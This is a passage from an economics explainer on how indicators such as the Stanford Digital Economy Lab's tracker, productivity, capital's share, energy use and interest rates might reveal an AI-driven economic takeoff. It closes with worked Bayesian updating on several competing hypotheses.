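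In mid-2026, forecasts still put the probability of human-level AI before 2040 above 95%, which left little room for it to rise. Forecasts of economic growth had attracted much less attention. Metaculus has a question on when world growth will first exceed 30% in a year, which is Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth. According to Andrews and Farboodi, that question had 144 participants in June 2026, compared with more than 1,900 for the question about general AI.

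Metaculus users don't bet money, so they lose no money if their answers to different questions conflict. Someone who expects human-level AI by 2040 and 3% growth in the following decade must think something will hold the economy back, such as the cost of running AI, slow progress in robotics or regulation. The platform's medians don't show which of these, if any, forecasters have in mind.

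## Reading the signs together

Most of the signs can move for reasons unrelated to a takeoff, but those reasons differ from sign to sign. A central bank can raise real interest rates without making any job easier to automate, and remote work can reduce the hiring of beginners without increasing electricity use. Several signs moving together are therefore stronger evidence than any one of them alone, unless they share an ordinary explanation.

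### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker is the most systematic attempt to combine these signs. It follows twelve US data series and grades each one as contradictory, neutral, mild or strong evidence of a takeoff, which the Lab now calls a transformation. The table gives the grades as of 1 July 2026. The Lab lists the series individually, but the table groups them by subject to show where they overlap.

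| Group | Series | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Output growth | Neutral |
| | Growth in total factor productivity | Neutral |
| | Growth in output per hour | Neutral |
| Capital's income | Capital's share of income | Strong |
| | Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral |
| | Highest network-adjusted capital share in any industry | Neutral |
| Information capital | Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
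| | Software as a share of software and research | Mild |
| | Software and research as a share of business assets | Strong |
| Energy | Growth in primary energy use | Neutral |
| | Growth in electricity generation | Mild |
| Interest rates | Ten-year real interest rate | Mild |

In May, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) graded two series as strong, three as mild and seven as neutral. The lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation in these grades, and it repeated that conclusion in a later update that includes data from July. By July, only the grade for real interest rates had changed, from neutral to mild.

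The tracker keeps three of the six tests in Nordhaus's 2021 article: productivity growth, capital's share and the share of information capital. The Lab dropped the elasticity of substitution and unmeasured productivity as too hard to track, and the capital-output ratio as ambiguous. It plans to add unmeasured benefits later, using surveys of how much money people would want in return for giving up a product. The average user's valuation of generative AI rose between July 2025 and March 2026, then fell slightly by July 2026.

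### How the tracker grades a series

For each series, the Lab fits a straight trend line to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measures how far and for how long the series tends to stray from it. It then simulates many histories with the same trend and the same kind of fluctuation. It refits the trend to each of them, to allow for error in the trend, and continues the simulations past 2019. In these continuations the trend stops in 2010 and stays flat.

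Finally, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab compares the latest one-year average of the actual data with the simulated averages. It grades a value at or above the 95th percentile as strong evidence, one between the 80th and the 95th as mild, one at or below the 20th as contradictory, and anything else as neutral. A small move across the 80th percentile is enough to change a grade. This may be all that happened to real interest rates, since the Lab described them in both editions of its tracker as elevated but not decisively outside their historical range.

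The Lab chose the flat line deliberately. A series that had been falling must climb back before it counts as evidence, while for one that had been rising, a continued rise counts. But this can make the test very easy for a rising series to pass. Suppose the trend in capital's share stood at 38% in 2010 and rises by 0.47 points a year, the rate Nordhaus found, and the share varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Leaving aside uncertainty about the trend, the 95th percentile is then about 40.5%, a level the trend line passes around 2015. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, the share would have counted as strong evidence of an AI transformation even though it was still following its old trend.

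Both of the tracker's strong grades are of this kind, since the Lab describes each series as continuing its historical upward trend. Continuation is some evidence of a takeoff, because a takeoff requires capital's share to keep rising. But if the trend had a 90% chance of continuing under a takeoff and a 75% chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.2.

Extending the old trends past 2010 would raise some other grades. Real interest rates fell for most of the two decades before 2019, and the share of information-processing equipment fell from 2000 to 2015, so their recent rises would look more surprising against a continued decline than against a flat line.

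### How many good grades chance would produce

If nothing had changed since 2010 and the percentiles were accurate, each of the twelve series would have a 20% chance of scoring mild or better, so an average of 2.4 would do so. In July, six did. If the series were also unrelated, six or more would score that well only about 2% of the time.

But the series are closely related. Both productivity measures start from the output figures, so a single revision to GDP can move all three growth series. The tracker counts electricity and primary energy separately, although power stations burn some of that primary energy. If the series within each of the table's five groups always scored mild or better together, the chance of six or more series scoring that well would be about 12%. If the two strong grades dropped to neutral because they reflect old trends, four series would still score mild or better,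 and even twelve unrelated series would reach four about one time in five.

The percentiles also compare the data only with a world in which nothing changed, not with an investment boom. A boom could raise all four of the series graded mild. In a boom, companies buy more equipment and software, use more electricity and compete for borrowed money. Because the Lab values equipment at current prices, more expensive chips can raise the equipment share without adding any computing power. Productivity growth and the network-adjusted shares, which would better distinguish a takeoff from a boom, are neutral.

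### The Federal Reserve economists' sequence

Soto, Thieu and Allen, the Federal Reserve economists who found a phase of building with no broad displacement, order their indicators instead of grading them. They follow the sequence in which earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, affected the economy. Capability and cost come first, then investment and adoption, then productivity and employment.

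The order of the signs helps determine how much a missing one matters. Normal productivity is weak evidence against a takeoff while most firms have barely started to use AI, but it would be much stronger evidence if they had used AI heavily for five years. The Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they have used AI, but not how intensively. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that most firms use AI little or not at all.

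Within the investment stage, data-centre construction comes before spending on the computers inside. If construction stopped growing while total investment kept rising, Soto and colleagues would suspect a shortage or a shift towards software. A slowdown in all investment could mean that demand has been met, that companies expect lower returns or that borrowing has become harder. Chip prices help distinguish these cases. They rise in a shortage while deliveries stall, but fall along with deliveries when demand fades.

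Soto and colleagues would take three observations as signs that the economy was moving beyond the building phase: a lasting change in employment among exposed workers, productivity gains that accompany investment, and a widening productivity gap between industries more and less exposed to AI. Construction alone would not cause any of these, so they are good evidence against a disappointing boom. They are weaker evidence against ordinary growth, because a useful but unexceptional technology could also cause them. For example, if exposed industries made up 30% of the economy and their productivity growth rose by one percentage point, total growth would rise by only 0.3 points.

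Productivity may already have risen that much. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, puts US productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the past decade. He believes companies are starting to benefit from earlier investment in AI, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. His own lab's tracker rates productivity growth as neutral, but both can be right because the tracker's baseline includes the fast growth around 2000. The Decoder notes that spending on data centres could explain much of the GDP growth he cites, and that he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. Carollo and colleagues attribute the faster productivity growth mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

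Productivity can also fall before it rises. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* describes a "productivity J-curve", in which firms adopting a major technology first divert resources into reorganising. If a firm takes 10 of its 100 employees off their usual work to redesign its procedures, its measured output per worker falls by about 10%, because better procedures aren't counted as output. Productivity could therefore dip early in a takeoff, which would make the takeoff hard to tell from a disappointing boom at that point.

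### The order in different futures

The Federal Reserve economists' sequence is based on past technologies, but a takeoff could begin in AI research and reach other industries much later or not at all. The next table gives a plausible order for four cases. The table omits real interest rates because they could respond to expectations at any point.

| Case | Early | Later | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
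| Acceleration confined to AI research | AI agents take a growing part of research budgets, and coding and mathematics scores rise faster | AI companies spend less on researchers | Wages, energy use and output hardly change |
| Broad takeoff | AI completes whole jobs reliably | AI's share of spending rises, and experienced office workers lose jobs | Productivity, capital's share and output growth rise |
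| Takeoff slowed by physical limits | AI completes office work cheaply | Chips, electricity and in-person work become more expensive | Output accelerates only as robots and factories multiply |
| Boom that disappoints | Investment, share prices and electricians' pay rise | AI revenue levels off and old chips lose value | Investment falls and weaker companies default |

Cunningham and colleagues model an acceleration confined to research by separating the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise output. The acceleration would be narrow if scores in coding and mathematics rose ever faster while success on freelance projects improved at the same pace as before.

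Rapid progress could also be a short spurt. Suppose training a model takes 100 days of computing, split equally between two steps, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total to 55 days, but making it a hundred times as efficient cuts it only to 50.5. An observer would see rapid progress and then almost none, unless AI learned to improve the other step too.

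If physical limits slow a takeoff, AI's share of income could be misleading. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a future in which AI's share of output may soar for a time and then fall when chips and robots become scarce. How high it rises depends on how much existing equipment AI can operate. An AI system can use an ordinary office computer straight away, but not a forklift built for a human driver. AI's share also rises and then shrinks in another future the paper describes, where AI remains a tool that needs human thinking. Human thinking is the scarce input in that future, so pay for it should hold up, whereas owners of chips and machines should gain if physical limits are the obstacle.

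A takeoff could also leave consumers too poor to buy what companies produce. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) describes how rapid adoption of AI could end in a financial crisis while GDP, productivity and company profits still looked healthy. Unusually, the paper specifies in advance what would count against its scenario. The evidence would go against it if, by 2028, wages in exposed occupations were growing at least as fast as average and new jobs that complement AI were appearing as quickly as in earlier waves of automation. Prices would also have to fall by more than pay, and defaults on private loans and mortgages would have to stay normal.

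### Comparing the signs

The lead times below are rough judgements for a broad takeoff. They count back from the year world growth passes 5%, which is where Davidson starts measuring.

| Sign | Lead time | Main false alarm | Main way of missing a takeoff | Quality of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips and data centres | Years | Investment boom | Better software needs fewer chips | Good, but mixed with other spending |
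| Rental price of older chips | 1–3 years | Temporary shortage | Better new chips lower rents | Poor |
| AI companies' revenue | 1–3 years | Sales to companies they fund | Competition passes gains to customers | Fair |
| Data centres' electricity use | 1–3 years | Investment boom | Rising efficiency | Fair, mostly estimates |
| Requests for grid connections | Years | Speculative requests | Companies generate their own power | Very poor |
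| Electricity generation | About a year | Electric cars and heating | AI needs little power at first | Very good |
| Energy use outside data centres | None | Ordinary industrialisation | Growth mostly in services | Good |
| Pay for AI researchers | Years | Rivalry and larger computing budgets | Automation makes researchers less scarce | Poor, mostly press reports |
| AI agents' share of research budgets | Years | Heavy use with little benefit | Chip shortages limit agents | Unpublished |
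| Faster progress on benchmarks | Years | Training on test questions | Tests become too easy | Good until models master the test |
| Price of a given test score | Years | Shrinking profit margins | Chip shortages keep prices high | Fair, depends on the index |
| AI's share of all spending | 1–3 years | Experiments and sales below cost | Prices fall faster than use rises | Fair |
| AI completing whole jobs | 1–5 years | Test jobs simpler than real ones | Developers keep their best systems private | Fair, but few jobs tested |
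| Employment in exposed jobs | 1–3 years | Recession or remote work | AI makes staff more productive | Good in the United States |
| Office pay relative to in-person pay | Under a year | Shortage of tradespeople | Workers change occupations | Good but slow |
| Real interest rates | Up to decades | Central banks and deficits | Precautionary saving | Very good |
| Bond yields around AI releases | Years | Other news | Effects in opposite directions cancel | Exact prices, few events |
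| AI share prices | Years | Optimism or market power | Higher interest rates offset profits | Very good |
| Growth forecasts | Years | Fashion | The median hides a minority | Few forecasters |
| Productivity growth | None to a year | Ordinary swings | Reorganisation costs | Fair, often revised |
| Capital's share of income | None | Housing or market power | Labour remains a bottleneck elsewhere | Fair |
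| Network-adjusted capital share | 1–3 years | High oil prices | A few steps still need people | Fair but late |
| Capital-output ratio | Unclear | Equipment awaiting customers | It can rise or fall | Fair |
| Output growth | None | Recovery from a slump | Decisive events come first | Good, often revised |

Output growth is a late sign, but a large and lasting rise would be hard to attribute to anything but AI. Kokotajlo argues that other technologies, such as fusion power or space mining, are very unlikely to speed up world growth in the next twenty years or so. Early signs are harder to interpret because the best-measured ones, such as share prices and interest rates, reflect opinion or conditions unrelated to AI. Several of the signs that would best distinguish a takeoff from a boom depend on figures that companies keep private. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how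 fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

Official statistics also have gaps, and Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, point to improvements in quality, changes in how firms work and inputs that cross borders. International accounting standards now treat AI as an asset of its own, but statisticians still have to decide what it is worth. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI economy*, estimate that the AI sector's output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,500% in 2024 and again in 2025. How much this adds to total growth depends on the prices used, so the estimate alone does not show that a takeoff has begun. If the sector made up 0.1% of the economy and its output grew 26-fold, it would add 2.5 percentage points at the old prices. If its prices also fell by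 a factor of 26, so that customers spent the same as before, it would add only about 0.1 points at the new prices.

### Adding a sign to the odds

In the invented example of a surge in AI investment, the probabilities ended at 22% for takeoff, 65% for a disappointing boom and 14% for ordinary growth. Suppose large numbers of experienced office workers then start to lose their jobs in occupations whose work AI can do. The observer gives this a probability of 0.6 under takeoff and 0.2 under each of the other two, since a recession could also cause it.

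| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of job losses | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | 22% | 0.6 | 0.13 | 45% |
| Boom that disappoints | 65% | 0.2 | 0.13 | 45% |
| Ordinary growth | 14% | 0.2 | 0.03 | 10% |

Takeoff and the boom are now equally likely. If the job losses had not come, the observer would have used the probabilities of seeing no job losses, 0.4 under takeoff and 0.8 under the boom, and the probability of takeoff would have fallen to 12%. Someone who updates when a sign appears but not when one fails to appear will drift towards believing in a takeoff whatever happens.

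Next, pay for new staff falls in the same occupations. If the observer again multiplies by 0.6 and 0.2, takeoff jumps to 71%. But that would be a mistake, because those probabilities are for someone who doesn't yet know about the job losses. If a recession caused the losses, it would very probably reduce starting pay as well. The correct likelihood ratio is

P(lower pay, given takeoff and job losses) ÷ P(lower pay, given a rival and job losses)

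where P means probability. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the ratio is about 1.1, and takeoff rises only from 45% to 48%. The same correction applies to the Stanford tracker. If companies buy more chips and software, they can raise all three measures of information capital, so three good grades there are worth little more than one.

A sign is much stronger evidence of takeoff if a recession would push it the other way. High rents for older chips are an example, since companies short of customers usually cut their spending on computing. If the combination of continued high rents and job losses among office workers has a probability of 0.5 under takeoff and only 0.1 under either rival explanation, seeing it raises the probability of takeoff from 45% to about 80%. Payroll records could show the job losses within a month or two, but there is no comparable public record of chip rents.
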